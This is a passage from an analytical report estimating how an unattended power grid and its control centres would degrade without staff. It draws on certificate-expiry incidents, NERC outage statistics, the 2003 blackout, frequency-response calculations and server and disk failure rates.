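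On the first two days, staff investigated a "node offline" alarm and confirmed that a GPS clock had failed. They installed a new one on the third day. Logging problems followed, and workstations began to show different times. On the fourth day, staff forced the servers to use the new clock, and the servers lost the connections that carried monitoring and control. Staff later discovered that the new clock was 1,024 weeks slow, or about 19.6 years. They disconnected it, reconfigured the servers and restored the system. Dajewski doesn't say how many hours the connections were down and reports no loss of power.

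An error of exactly 1,024 weeks is easy to miss because the clock still shows the right time of day and day of the week, and only the date is wrong. One lesson from the case is that staff should check both the date and the time whenever they change a time source.

The order of events suggests that an ordinary safeguard worked until somebody overrode it. Common time software won't correct a clock by more than 1,000 seconds unless an administrator tells it to, which may be why the servers kept working on the third day. Dajewski doesn't identify what broke the connections on the fourth day, but a clock jump of nearly 20 years could have invalidated certificates or blocked logins.

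The repair did more damage than the original fault. Without a GPS clock, the servers would have drifted slowly, and most of the connections would probably have lasted a long time. An unattended utility would have avoided this outage because nobody would have installed the replacement clock. An AI agent managing the servers could easily have made the same mistake as the staff, since forcing a server to accept a new clock looks like a sensible repair to anyone who hasn't checked the date.

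A receiver with old firmware can also pass its own rollover date while it sits in a storeroom, so some of a utility's spare GPS clocks may give the wrong date when somebody connects them.

The utility's new design has four GPS clocks, each with an internal oscillator that keeps time if the signal disappears. A server with two clocks that disagree can't determine which is wrong. With three it can follow the majority, and with four it can still do so after one fails. Until the new clocks arrive, the servers check their time against each other and against network switches. Staff also periodically check the main servers by hand, which would stop at an unattended site.

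### Expired certificates at utilities

Published cases of expired certificates in control systems are hard to find. PKI Solutions' *Expired Certificate Revocation List* describes the closest case, in which dispatchers at an unnamed regional electric utility couldn't reach the repair crews they were ready to send out after a severe tornado. A server had failed to publish a new certificate revocation list, the old list had expired, and the dispatch system refused every connection because it could no longer check the crews' certificates.

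The utility's staff searched for four hours before they called a consultant from PKI Solutions, who found the cause within 30 minutes. The storm had already brought down power lines, so the expired list caused no blackout, but customers waited longer for repairs. PKI Solutions tells this story to sell monitoring software and gives no date or name, so it can't be checked. The mechanism is still credible because revocation lists expire so soon.

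The storm made a small fault serious, since crews and dispatchers needed each other most that day. It also misled the people looking for the cause, because a damaged radio mast is a much more obvious explanation after a tornado than an out-of-date file on a certificate server.

NERC's published lessons contain little else of this kind. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarises 35 lessons from October 2020 to March 2024, and none of the summaries names an expired certificate, an expired licence or a wrong clock. The control-centre failures among them had other causes:

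- An antivirus program locked up the EMS servers.
- The EMS paused at several utilities while staff installed a new database.
- Software versions differed between the test and production systems.
- A pair of network switches failed only halfway, so the backup didn't take over properly, and the utility lost monitoring for more than 30 minutes.

Many of these failures began when somebody made a change, and nobody would make such changes at an unattended utility. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) lists two further lessons, one about a SCADA system that switched to its backup and one about a loss of telecommunications after poor oversight of a contractor. Expired licences are just as rare in the published record, although NERC's outage data for 2024 include an expired VPN licence.

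This absence is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. NERC covers the high-voltage grid in North America, so its lessons leave out most local distribution networks and the rest of the world. It also writes lessons about only some incidents, and writes each one with the utility concerned. Control Global's *Why won't NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* complains that NERC plays down the reporting of cyber incidents, citing the GPS clock case among its examples. The complaint is about labels, but poor labels also make it harder to search the record for a particular cause.

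Cases are also scarce because many control devices have no certificates, and others have certificates that last ten years or more. A utility that began to encrypt its substation links in 2020 with ten-year certificates won't have reached its first expiry date yet. The number of cases could therefore rise in the 2030s even if utilities manage their certificates as well as they do now.

### One certificate in many telephone networks

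Expired certificates have caused failures at telecoms companies, though the utility record contains no failure of this kind. On 6 December 2018 a certificate expired in equipment made by Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms manufacturer. The equipment registers phones on a mobile network and tracks them as they move. AppViewX's *How a Single Digital Certificate Expiry Impacted 11 Countries?* reports that more than 32 million people in the United Kingdom lost 4G data and text messages. They were customers of O2 and of smaller brands that used its network. The failure also reached other countries, including Japan, where SoftBank's network went down.

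Ericsson announced the same day that most of the affected networks were working again and that it was still helping the rest. Its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, said that the company was withdrawing the faulty software. AppViewX, which sells software for managing certificates, blames a lack of monitoring for the outage. The outage affected more than telephones, and the council in Angus, Scotland, reported that none of the parking meters in its off-street car parks worked.

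Operators in several countries failed on the same day because they had bought the same product. Spare equipment in a second building would not have helped them if it contained the same certificate. The two firewalls at the grid operator had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

The case matters to electric utilities because the wide-area network between a control centre and its substations usually belongs to another company. Some utilities also use mobile networks to reach small sites. Such a utility could renew all its own certificates on time, or have an AI agent do so, and still lose contact with its RTUs because of an expired certificate that only its telephone company's supplier can replace.

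### Microsoft 365 in August 2026

Microsoft's office services failed around the world on the afternoon of 31 August 2026, European time. Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026) lists email, Teams, file storage and the administration website among the affected services. People couldn't log in to Outlook or send or receive messages.

An expired certificate was probably involved. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces an error message that a particular certificate "is expired", which a reader received while trying to change a customer's settings. The blog concludes that Microsoft forgot to renew the certificate. Microsoft blamed a "core authentication configuration" that several internal services shared, and didn't mention a certificate. The two accounts are compatible, because services in a large data centre often use certificates to prove their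 identity to each other. Microsoft may have forgotten the renewal, but the same message would appear if a new certificate had never reached the servers.

Microsoft is one of the world's largest software companies, but its repair was slow. Monitor's *Microsoftov težaven ponedeljek* (2026) reports that Microsoft first tried to reinstall the authentication components, but they didn't install correctly on some servers. Engineers then distributed a fix more widely and restarted parts of the system. Email began to flow again overnight, but searches still failed on Tuesday morning. Born's *EX1464935* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's status page at 00:30 on 3 September, more than two days after the problems began, some users still couldn't download attachments or log in to Outlook on the web. None of these accounts mentions a loss of physical service.

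Replacing one certificate takes minutes when everything else works. In this incident, engineers had to find the cause, test a repair, install it on a very large number of servers and restart many of them. Most of the delay came after the certificate had stopped working, so an AI agent that renews certificates early is much more useful than one that repairs the damage afterwards.

Some customers couldn't open the administration website they would have used to investigate the failure. An AI agent that relied on the same website would have had the same problem. The agent could also fail along with the service it was meant to repair. Born's Tech and Windows World mentions a report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was affected too, but doesn't establish a common cause. A utility whose agent runs in a distant data centre would need to know which certificates and login services the agent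 depends on.

### Certificates that ended early

In October 2026 GoDaddy, which sells domain names and issues certificates, revoked about 400,000 certificates before their end dates. Mozilla's *GoDaddy* (2026), the company's incident report on the browser maker's public bug tracker, attributes this to a mismatch, noticed by an outsider, between some certificates and GoDaddy's published description of them. The differences were in policy identifiers and a link to a policy document. GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the description and resumed.

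The correction did not fix the certificates already in use. The CA/Browser Forum's rules required GoDaddy to revoke those within five days, whether or not the mismatch endangered anyone. GoDaddy counted 404,607 of them and began contacting customers on 14 October, with the deadline late on 18 October.

| Time | Certificates revoked | Share of the first count |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October, 23:45 UTC (deadline) | 170,566 | 42% |
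| 19 October, 05:29 UTC | 227,422 | 56% |
| 22 October (update) | 378,067 | 93% |

*403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GoDaddy had reduced the total to 403,643 by 22 October, and that the other 25,576 certificates had expired. According to its updates on Mozilla's tracker, GoDaddy emailed, texted and phoned customers, paying particular attention to government, financial and health organisations. The missed deadline gave many of them extra days to install replacements.

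*GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the affected sites included some belonging to the government of Gibraltar. Antipov adds that visitors could see security warnings or lose access altogether until the government's IT department installed new certificates. The servers were working normally. GoDaddy also had to remind customers that a new certificate has no effect while the server still presents the old one.

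About 98% of the certificates were of the simplest type, for which the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Software can replace these without human help, but many renewal programs check only the end date and would not replace a certificate with months left. A recent extension to the ACME protocol lets an authority tell the program to renew early. An unattended server needs a renewal program that supports this extension, or an AI agent that reads the authority's emails and acts on them within days.

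Similar compliance errors occurred at two other authorities earlier in the year. *Compliance Update* (2026), a notice from the authority SSL.com, describes a mass revocation on 3 April after a supplier's component broke the rules for domain checks, although the checks had succeeded. In May, Let's Encrypt, which issues many free certificates, found that some of its new intermediate certificates lacked a required field. According to its report, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), it stopped issuing certificates, changed its configuration and started again. Antipov puts the interruption at several hours. An interruption of that length could let a certificate expire if the server waits until the last day to renew, but it is harmless if the server renews weeks early.

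If only the utility has no staff, people at the certificate authority can still revoke the certificate for its website or remote-access portal, and nobody will replace it. If the certificate authority has no staff either, a mass revocation is unlikely, and the certificates will last until they expire.

### Without anyone to respond

Case reports show that these faults occur in practice and that working software does refuse expired certificates and lists. They can't show how often, because nobody counts the systems that reached an end date without trouble. Software that fails open keeps running, so its expiry is rarely reported, though Microsoft did explain the consequences in advance for the Secure Boot certificates of 2011. A collection of incidents therefore makes expiry look more harmful than it is on average, but it also leaves out the small outages that staff fixed before anyone outside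 noticed.

The reports also don't cover what happens after months of neglect. The last column of this table gives a guess for each fault, based on its mechanism.

| Case | Outage with staff present | Likely course with no response |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall pair | Not stated | All RTU links stay down until the firewalls lose power and restart |
| Replacement GPS clock | Not stated; repaired on day four | No such outage, since nobody installs the clock; the servers slowly drift |
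| Utility's revocation list | More than four hours | Links stay down until the server publishes a new list |
| Ericsson equipment | Most networks back the same day | Mobile data stays down |
| Microsoft 365 | More than two days for some functions | Email and logins stay down |
| GoDaddy certificates | Varied by website | Some visitors stay locked out until the next automatic renewal, or permanently if renewal is manual |

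Apart from the clock fault, none of these faults reliably ends by itself. An outage that lasts four hours in a staffed company could be permanent in an empty building. The nearest evidence comes from US government shutdowns, when certificates lapsed while staff were furloughed, although those staff eventually returned.

The utility cases suggest that the electricity supply can continue for a few hours after operators lose view and control. NERC and Dajewski both describe such losses, and neither reports a blackout. But operators were on duty in both cases, and in the firewall case they could ask neighbouring utilities for help. None of these incidents lasted long enough to test how an unattended grid would perform during months without RTU links.

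## Outage records of electricity control centres

NERC's outage statistics give a better idea than published incidents of how often control centres fail. *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 231 energy management system (EMS) outages of more than 30 minutes between 2020 and 2024. EMS outages lasted 77 minutes on average over those years, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time. These figures reflect both how often an EMS fails and how quickly staff repair it, and nobody would repair an unattended system when it failed.

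### What NERC counts

Since April 2019 a mandatory standard has required utilities to report an energy management system (EMS) outage when a staffed control centre completely loses monitoring or control for at least 30 continuous minutes. A voluntary programme also accepts reports of partial losses. The *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) from MRO, NERC's regional body for the central United States and parts of Canada, defines an outage under this programme as a loss of monitoring or control that significantly affects operating decisions for at least 30 minutes.

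The mandatory standard seems to have reduced voluntary reporting. NERC found in 2021 that utilities apparently thought it meant they no longer had to report partial losses. Reported failures of the state estimator or the program that simulates equipment failures were 25% below their 2018 level in 2019 and 60% below it in 2020. All reported EMS outages fell from 88 in 2018 to 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020, but some of that decline was probably due to less reporting. The later decline, to 33 in 2023 and 42 in 2024, came after the standard had taken effect and may reflect more real improvement.

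The 30-minute threshold also excludes short failures, such as a server crash that an administrator fixes with a restart ten minutes later. At an unattended utility, the same crash could last indefinitely.

Software problems were the leading contributor to the outages of 2020–2024. They included bugs, corrupted databases, memory faults and errors in the grid model. Communications and maintenance came next, with maintenance covering mistakes during upgrades and settings that no longer matched the grid. Outside communication companies accounted for only 13 of the 231 outages.

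Of the 42 outages in 2024, 27 were complete losses of monitoring or control. In some, the EMS was running in one control centre while the operators worked in another, and the link between the two broke. The causes were a collapsed VPN tunnel (an encrypted connection), an expired VPN licence and a firewall fault. The replacement GPS clock described earlier is also from the 2024 data. An AI agent that connected from outside the utility could easily lose access to working software in the same way. NERC recommends separate communication paths and a register of licence expiry dates.

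Regional figures for 2025 look similar. MRO recorded four EMS outages averaging 84 minutes, all during or shortly after routine maintenance. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, from the regional body for most of Texas, lists five outages averaging about 79 minutes. With so few outages a year, one long failure can greatly change a regional average, and MRO's has ranged from 49 to 234 minutes since 2021.

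### Two weeks of outages without a blackout

The 220 EMS outages from 2018 to 2020 and the 42 in 2024 caused no loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. At 77 minutes each, however, these 262 outages add up to only about 336 hours, or two weeks. In 113 of them, the utility lost only the state estimator or the simulation of equipment failures.

If the risk of a blackout is the same in every hour without an EMS, and no blackout occurs in a total time T, the rate could still be as high as about 3/T at the 95% confidence level. For T = 14 days, that is one blackout every 4.7 days. The true rate is probably much lower, but two weeks is too short a period to show that.

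People also worked around the missing software during those two weeks. A FERC and NERC study of how utilities would restore the grid after a blackout without SCADA or EMS shows that much of this work is physical. The eight participating utilities said they would send field staff to substations to read instruments and operate breakers. Without SCADA, they could still start their blackstart generators, which need no power from the grid, and reconnect parts of the grid that had separated. Restoration would take longer than usual, especially in the later stages, which need more coordination.

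The study's recommendations are mostly about people and supplies. It advises utilities to plan food, shelter and transport for the extra staff, check that their voice links can handle the additional calls, and make sure that backup power at important substations lasts longer than the batteries normally would. In one of the study's scenarios, restoration starts slowly and the RTUs' backup supplies run out at many substations. The control centre would then be unable to monitor or control those sites even if its own computers worked.

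These results may be too optimistic for an average utility, because FERC and NERC chose participants they considered competent and looked for experience with hurricanes, severe winters or earlier blackouts. The results are clearer for an unattended utility, where an AI agent might plan the order of restoration and work out what to switch, but the plan would fail because nobody is there to go to the substations.

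The pandemic in 2020 was a mild test of disrupted staffing. NERC reports that some responses were slower because utilities had not planned well enough for remote work or for splitting shifts between control centres. Losses of SCADA rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020, but the median EMS outage lengthened only from 60 to 62.5 minutes. Utilities could evidently cope with unusual working arrangements, but staff could still log in or travel to a site, so the pandemic did not test how the systems would run with no staff at all.

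### The alarm failure of August 2003

A fault in an energy management system (EMS) contributed to the largest blackout in North American history. On 14 August 2003, at 14:14, the alarm function failed in the EMS of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The system's displays still worked, and the operators received no warning that the alarms had stopped.

According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical report on the event, FirstEnergy's computer staff didn't know about the alarm failure until 14:54. They restored the energy management system but didn't fully test its critical functions, and they didn't effectively communicate the alarm failure to the operators. Shortly after 15:05, the utility lost the high-voltage Chamberlin-Harding line. An operator who knew about the alarm failure could have found the line outage on the displays that still worked.

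Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes how FirstEnergy's operators did not notice when three of its high-voltage lines failed after touching trees. Investigators concluded that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, as Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports. The failure spread, and about two hours after the alarms stopped working, 50 million people in eight states and Canada lost power.

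The alarm fault was one of several causes of the outage. The Register (2004) reports that the official investigation listed it among the direct causes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) names operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of the reactive power that keeps voltage up. On a day with more reserve, the same software fault might have had no consequences.

The operators in 2003 didn't know they had lost part of their view of the grid, whereas operators who lose a whole EMS usually notice and start telephoning. Lines failed and nobody responded, so the case is closer to an unattended grid than most of NERC's outages are. It still understates the risk to an unattended grid, because neighbouring utilities had staff and working control centres.

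Today's mandatory reporting standard would probably not cover an alarm failure like this alone, because it isn't a complete loss of monitoring or control. A count of reported outages can therefore miss faults more dangerous than the ones it includes.

An AI agent that restarted the EMS and saw all its programs running could have reached the same false conclusion as the computer staff. To avoid this, it would need to create a test alarm and check that the alarm appeared on the operators' screens. A simple program without AI could run this test every minute.

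### How long an unattended EMS might last

NERC's availability and duration figures imply that a system has an outage roughly once every 22 months. A system that is available 99.992% of the time is out of service for about 42 minutes a year, which at 77 minutes per outage is 0.55 outages a year. The 231 outages in five years average 46 a year, so the calculation appears to cover about 85 systems.

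If failures come at a constant rate r and nobody repairs them, the chance that an EMS still works after t years is e^(−rt). The table below applies this formula to three counts of failures.

| Failures counted | Rate per year | Failed within a month | Failed within a year | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete losses only | 0.35 | 3% | 30% | 24 months |
| All reported outages | 0.55 | 4% | 42% | 15 months |
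| Reported outages plus an estimate of shorter ones | 1.03 | 8% | 64% | 8 months |

The first row assumes that 64% of outages are complete losses, as in 2024. The last row adds outages that ended within 30 minutes. It assumes that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a repair in the next minute is always the same. Under this assumption, 53% of all outages reach 30 minutes, and those last another 47 minutes on average. This model predicts a median of 63 minutes for reported outages, close to the 60 to 62.5 minutes that NERC found in 2018–2020. The last row is probably still too pessimistic, because some short outages end when a backup server takes over automatically.

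These estimates assume a constant failure rate, which is probably too high for the first months and too low after a few years. Many outages follow upgrades or changes of settings, and this work would stop when the administrators left. All four outages in MRO's region in 2025 were linked to maintenance, and if every utility were like the ones there, the failure rate might drop sharply at first. It would rise later as certificates and licences expired, disks filled up and equipment failed. A control centre has spare servers and network links, but if one of a pair fails and nobody replaces it, the service stops when the other fails.

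The result also depends on how many control centres have to keep working. With 85 energy management systems and 46 outages a year, the first failure in North America would come after about eight days on average, while half the systems would still be running after 15 months. A program that automatically restarted failed software could turn many of these permanent failures back into short ones, but it could not fix a broken link or a dead power supply.

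### The role of AGC

When an energy management system (EMS) fails, the loss of automatic generation control (AGC) affects the grid's balance most immediately. AGC corrects the frequency error that remains after governors respond and ensures that the right utility makes the correction.

An interconnected grid consists of balancing areas, each of which matches its own generation to its own demand and its agreed trade with neighbours. Every few seconds AGC calculates an area control error (ACE), which in simplified form is:

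ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − 60 Hz)

Here β is the area's frequency bias, roughly the power response of its generators and loads to a 1 Hz change in frequency. For example, an area scheduled to export 1,000 MW exports only 900 MW because its own demand has risen. The frequency is 59.98 Hz and β is 2,000 MW per Hz. The ACE is −100 − 40, or −140 MW, so AGC signals the area's generators to produce 140 MW more.

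A neighbouring area with the same β has the same low frequency. Its governors have already added 40 MW, so it exports 40 MW more than scheduled. Its ACE is 40 − 40, or zero, so its AGC correctly makes no change. If the first area's AGC fails, its neighbours' AGC won't make up the shortage, and the frequency stays low.

AGC needs no moment-to-moment input from an operator. It would continue after the staff left, until the EMS failed or the generators AGC controls reached their limits. It may also be more durable than the average EMS function. Balancing authorities, the organisations that run AGC, sent NERC only four EMS outage reports in 2019 and three in 2020. Some utilities in the study by FERC and NERC have a backup program that calculates ACE from separate data links, so they can return to normal balancing without the EMS.

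Matching supply to demand through a whole day also requires dispatch, deciding which power stations start, stop or change their output. Grid operators do this with software that plans hours or a day ahead. AGC can only adjust the plants that operators have made available to it through dispatch.

### A day without dispatch

NERC's measurements of frequency response allow a rough estimate of how far governors alone could carry the grid. Frequency response is the imbalance, in megawatts, that moves the frequency by 0.1 Hz once governors have reacted. In 2024 NERC evaluated 44 events in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains. The mean response was 2,673 MW per 0.1 Hz. For a change of 0.5 Hz, the imbalance would be:

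2,673 × 5 = 13,365 MW, or about 13 GW

A fall of 0.5 Hz takes the frequency to 59.5 Hz. At about that frequency, the first load-shedding relays in the east typically start to disconnect customers. Based on the median response, a loss of 11.6 GW of generation would cause this fall. The exact figure is uncertain, and ranges from 6.1 GW based on the year's weakest response to 32.3 GW based on its strongest.

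Ordinary changes in demand are much larger than 13 GW. NERC's total for electricity use in 2024 equals an average of 553 GW across North America. If the Eastern Interconnection uses about two-thirds of that, its demand averages roughly 370 GW, and 13 GW is less than 4% of its average. Demand commonly rises by at least a fifth of the average, or about 74 GW, between the low point at night and the daily peak. If it rises steadily over 12 hours, it increases by 13 GW in about two hours.

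Higher demand in one region could use up the whole margin. MISO runs the grid in much of the central United States, and its demand averaged 73 GW in autumn 2025, according to a presentation in Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*. An 18% rise would add 13 GW. Demand peaked that season at 106 GW, 33 GW above the average, though that gap isn't a rise within a single day.

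The effect of losing dispatch depends on the time of day. If every plant kept the output it had before dawn, the grid would probably start shedding load during the morning. If dispatch stopped in the late afternoon, demand would fall first and the frequency would rise. Governors would reduce output, and some generators might disconnect to protect themselves. In either case the problem would appear within a day.

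Load shedding could absorb one morning's increase in demand, because relays can disconnect up to a quarter of the load. But nobody would reconnect those customers in the evening, so the grid would have too much generation as the remaining demand fell overnight.

#### Limits of the estimate

The calculation assumes that frequency changes in proportion to the imbalance, but NERC's measurements come from much smaller disturbances. At the mean response, a sudden loss of 1,000 MW lowers the eastern frequency by only 0.037 Hz. Many governors ignore deviations of up to about 0.036 Hz, so they hardly respond to such a loss. More of them would respond to a large fall in frequency, so the 13 GW figure could be too low.

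Other effects work in the opposite direction. A generator already at full output can't add power. Many plants also have a controller that returns the unit to its set point after a few minutes, which cancels the governor's response. This matters more during a slow morning rise in demand than after a sudden loss of generation, because the controller has more time to act. Lines could also overload before the frequency reached 59.5 Hz, as in the simulation by Guttromson and colleagues, and the grid could split into parts with much less response than the whole.

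The estimate does not include plant staff, who could raise or lower output by hand if they stayed at work and watched the frequency. It also does not include changes in wind and sunshine, which can add to the swing in demand or offset part of it.

The weather can matter a great deal in Texas. The Texas grid is smaller than the eastern one but responds strongly for its size, with a frequency response that Texas RE puts at 2,127 MW per 0.1 Hz for 2025, against a required minimum of 455 MW. Solar output sometimes fell by more than 15,000 MW in an hour as the sun set. By the same linear calculation, that would lower the frequency by 0.7 Hz if no other plant replaced the lost power. Much of the strong response comes from batteries, whose capacity reached more than 17,000 MW by the end of 2025. They react quickly but run down, and a person or program has to plan when they recharge.

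Texas RE also notes that the lowest frequency after a large generator fails depends on the governors and on inertia, the energy stored in heavy rotating machines. Inertia gives governors time to act in the first seconds, but it is almost no help in a shortage that grows over an hour.

#### Relays that act wrongly

Without dispatch, the grid depends heavily on its relays, which sometimes operate incorrectly even when staff maintain them. In 2024, protection systems on the North American high-voltage grid operated 19,370 times. NERC recorded 1,085 misoperations, a rate of 5.6%, including cases where relays disconnected healthy equipment or failed to disconnect a fault. Of 60 larger transmission disturbances that year, 34 involved at least one misoperation.

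Human error, mostly incorrect settings, caused 43% of the misoperations. A wrong setting stays in the relay after the engineer leaves and may have no effect until an unusual fault occurs. Some lines reconnect automatically after a fault, but others stay disconnected until somebody checks them, so an unattended grid would gradually lose lines that had nothing wrong with them.

### Physical equipment for comparison

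Power stations fail much more often than control centres. The usual measure of generator failures is the forced outage rate, which is the hours a generator loses to unplanned failures as a share of those hours plus the hours it runs. The rate also counts periods of reduced output. American Public Power Association (2026) reports that the rate for conventional generators in North America rose from a normal range of 7–8% to 9.2% in 2025. Utility Dive (2026) reports that most of the increase came from coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants, which also generate electricity from their exhaust heat.

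Control-centre software is unavailable 0.008% of the time, so a rate of 9.2% is more than a thousand times as high. Much of this gap comes from repair times. If a typical generator repair took three days, a 9.2% rate would mean a failure after about 30 days of running, compared with 22 months for an EMS. Some repairs take far longer, and Texas RE mentions one coal unit that was out of service for 15 consecutive months.

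A grid can survive these failures because it has thousands of generators and keeps some in reserve. Without repairs the reserve would shrink every week. Fuel is another limit. Most gas plants need continuous delivery by pipeline, coal plants have a stockpile, and a reactor contains enough fuel for many months.

Substation batteries have to power the relays, RTUs and breaker controls only while the normal supply to their chargers is out. If they run down before it returns, restoring the grid requires portable generators and people to connect them.

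| Equipment | How often it fails, or how long it lasts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional generators, North America | 9.2% forced outage rate in 2025 | American Public Power Association |
| Coal, gas and other thermal generators, Texas | 12.6% forced outage rate in 2025 | Texas RE |
| Coal generators alone, Texas | 24.1% forced outage rate in 2025 | Texas RE |
| Substation batteries without charging | Often about 8 hours | Common design practice |
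| Coal stockpile without deliveries | Weeks to a few months | Common practice |
| Reactor fuel | 18–24 months between refuellings | Common US practice |

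## Failure rates of servers, storage and historians

A restart can clear many software faults, but it can't repair a failed disk or power supply. Operators of large data centres publish failure rates for some of these parts. These rates can be used to estimate how long a control centre's spare equipment would last if nobody replaced anything.

### Disks

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published data on its hard disks for 13 years. The failure rate was 1.36% in 2025, down from 1.55% in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* lists 4,317 failures in 115.6 million days of operation for 2025. Backblaze (2026) reports an annualised rate of 1.24% for the first three months of 2026.

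Individual disk models can have much higher failure rates. In the last quarter of 2025, one model, with about 1,070 disks roughly seven and a half years old, had an annualised failure rate of 10.29%. None of those disks failed in the next quarter, so a small group's failure rate in a single quarter is a poor predictor of its later rates.

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) models long-term survival from the records of 504,624 disks. For eight recent models, it estimates that 90–98% of disks last five years and 73–94% last ten. The ten-year figures are largely extrapolation, because only 2% of the recorded running time comes from disks older than eight years. Still, most disks should outlive the three to five years that NIST gives for typical IT components, a range that seems to reflect when owners replace equipment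 more than when it breaks.

These rates come from disks that Backblaze's staff look after. Backblaze also counts a disk as failed if staff remove it because it seems likely to fail, and at an unattended site such a disk might run for years longer. But the staff also prevent failures. In early 2026 they found that some disks were failing when the power was turned off and on again, so they began doing so less often. A timer that cuts the power every month, as used to clear a counter fault in a firewall, could therefore be risky for a server with old disks. Restarting the server through its software avoids most of that risk.

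Servers often mirror their data on two disks. A disk with an annual failure rate of 1.36% has a 6.6% chance of failing within five years. If failures are independent, the chance that both disks fail in that time is 0.066², or about 0.4%.

However, disks of the same model don't always fail independently. Amer and Long describe a Seagate model of which 2.7% failed in 2012, 5.4% in 2013 and 47.2% in 2014. Among disks aged one to two years, the rate rose tenfold between spring 2013 and summer 2014, so age alone can't explain the increase. The records don't show the cause. At the 2014 rate, an unrepaired mirrored pair would have had about a 22% chance of losing both disks within a year.

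### Servers, power supplies and batteries

A typical server at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has at least 24 memory modules, six solid-state disks, six fans, three power supplies, two processors and one motherboard, according to *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023). Even at optimistic annual failure rates of 0.1% per memory module and 0.2% per disk, the modules and disks alone produce 3.6 failures a year per 100 servers, or about 22 in six years. Other studies cited in *Hyrax* found rates of up to 1.6% per module and 1.2% per disk, which would mean 46 failures a year per 100 servers.

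Many of these faults don't have to stop the server. Azure usually shuts down a faulty machine until a technician repairs it, which takes a median of three days. Lyu and colleagues' system, Hyrax, switches off the broken memory module, disk or fan and returns the server to work with less capacity. In simulations of 66 server clusters over six years, it reduced repairs by 50–60%.

An AI agent could use the same method at a utility, since the method requires only a keyboard. The agent would first have to work out how to switch off parts, because Lyu and colleagues report that the ways of doing so are largely undocumented. A server with a dead motherboard would still stay down.

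*The Computer System Trail* (2026) summarises a study in which 3.9–8.3% of storage nodes in large data centres failed each year. A node is one running copy of the storage software, so this range only approximates the failure rate of a utility's servers.

The computers that run large AI models fail much more often. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM's AI clusters, equivalent to 22–46% a year. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses such machines automatically, but a technician still makes the repair. If a utility ran its AI agent on its own such hardware, the agent could easily fail before the servers it maintained.

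Comparable public figures for power supplies, fans and backup batteries are hard to find. Most servers have spare power supplies and fans, so the first failure usually does no harm. Batteries lose capacity with age and heat, but a weak one is harder to notice because it has no effect while the mains supply works. A control centre might run for years with a battery that could no longer power it through a short outage. Utilities find such batteries by testing them, which normally requires a visit.

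### Project Natick

In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed data centre off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, where nobody could repair its servers by hand, and raised it in July 2020. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 855 servers spent 25 months and eight days underwater, while 135 ran in an ordinary data centre on land for comparison.

| Group | Servers | Failed | Share | Approximate rate per year |
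|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | 855 | 6 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| On land | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | 2.8% |

The sources disagree about some of the counts. Microsoft counts 864 servers in the vessel, and the BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* reports eight failures underwater. Six failures would fit Microsoft's statement that the underwater rate was one-eighth of the rate on land, but eight would make it about one-sixth. The sealed servers were almost certainly more reliable, but "eight times" is only a rough estimate, because with so few failures the land rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30 times the underwater rate.

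Microsoft's team thought the two main reasons were that the vessel contained dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and that nobody was there to knock the components. According to DCD, Microsoft also credited the steady temperature of the sea. All three explanations are plausible, and Facebook (2020) lists corrosion from humidity among the causes of hardware failure in its data centres. The experiment can't separate their effects, because the vessel differed from the land site in all three ways.

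An abandoned control centre would share only one of these advantages, the absence of people. Its air would still contain oxygen, moisture and dust, and its temperature would depend on air conditioning that needs maintenance. Operators couldn't breathe in a nitrogen-filled control room, so a utility that wanted this protection would have to put its servers in a separate sealed room or cabinet before the staff left.

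Although nobody was on site at Natick, Microsoft's staff monitored it throughout, and it drew power from a grid that other people maintained. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), when a server failed, the remaining ones took over its work. Losing six of 855 interchangeable servers hardly matters, but a utility may run its SCADA software on only two servers.

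The test also ended before most of the servers would have begun to wear out. Microsoft planned to replace all the servers at such sites about every five years. It has since ended the project, although the head of its data-centre division told DCD that the design had worked.

### A redundant pair without repair

Control centres usually run important software on two servers, so that one can take over if the other fails. If p is the chance that a server fails within a year, the chance that it still works after t years is:

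R = (1 − p)^t

The pair fails only when both servers have failed, so the chance that at least one still works is:

1 − (1 − R)²

At the high end of the published range, a server's annual chance of failure, p, is 8.3%. Its chance of still working after five years, R, is 0.917⁵, or 64.8%. The chance that both servers in a pair have failed by then is 0.352², or 12.4%, so the chance that at least one still works is 87.6%.

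This assumes that the two failures are independent. Amer and Long cite a study of Google's data centres which found that models that assume independence overstate availability, because failures come in bursts. Two servers in one room often share a cooling system and may run identical firmware.

*Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (2026) gives typical mean times between failures for the parts of a liquid cooling loop. They are 50,000 hours for the pump, 100,000 for the electronic drive that controls its speed and 200,000 for a valve. If the loop needs all three, their failure rates add up:

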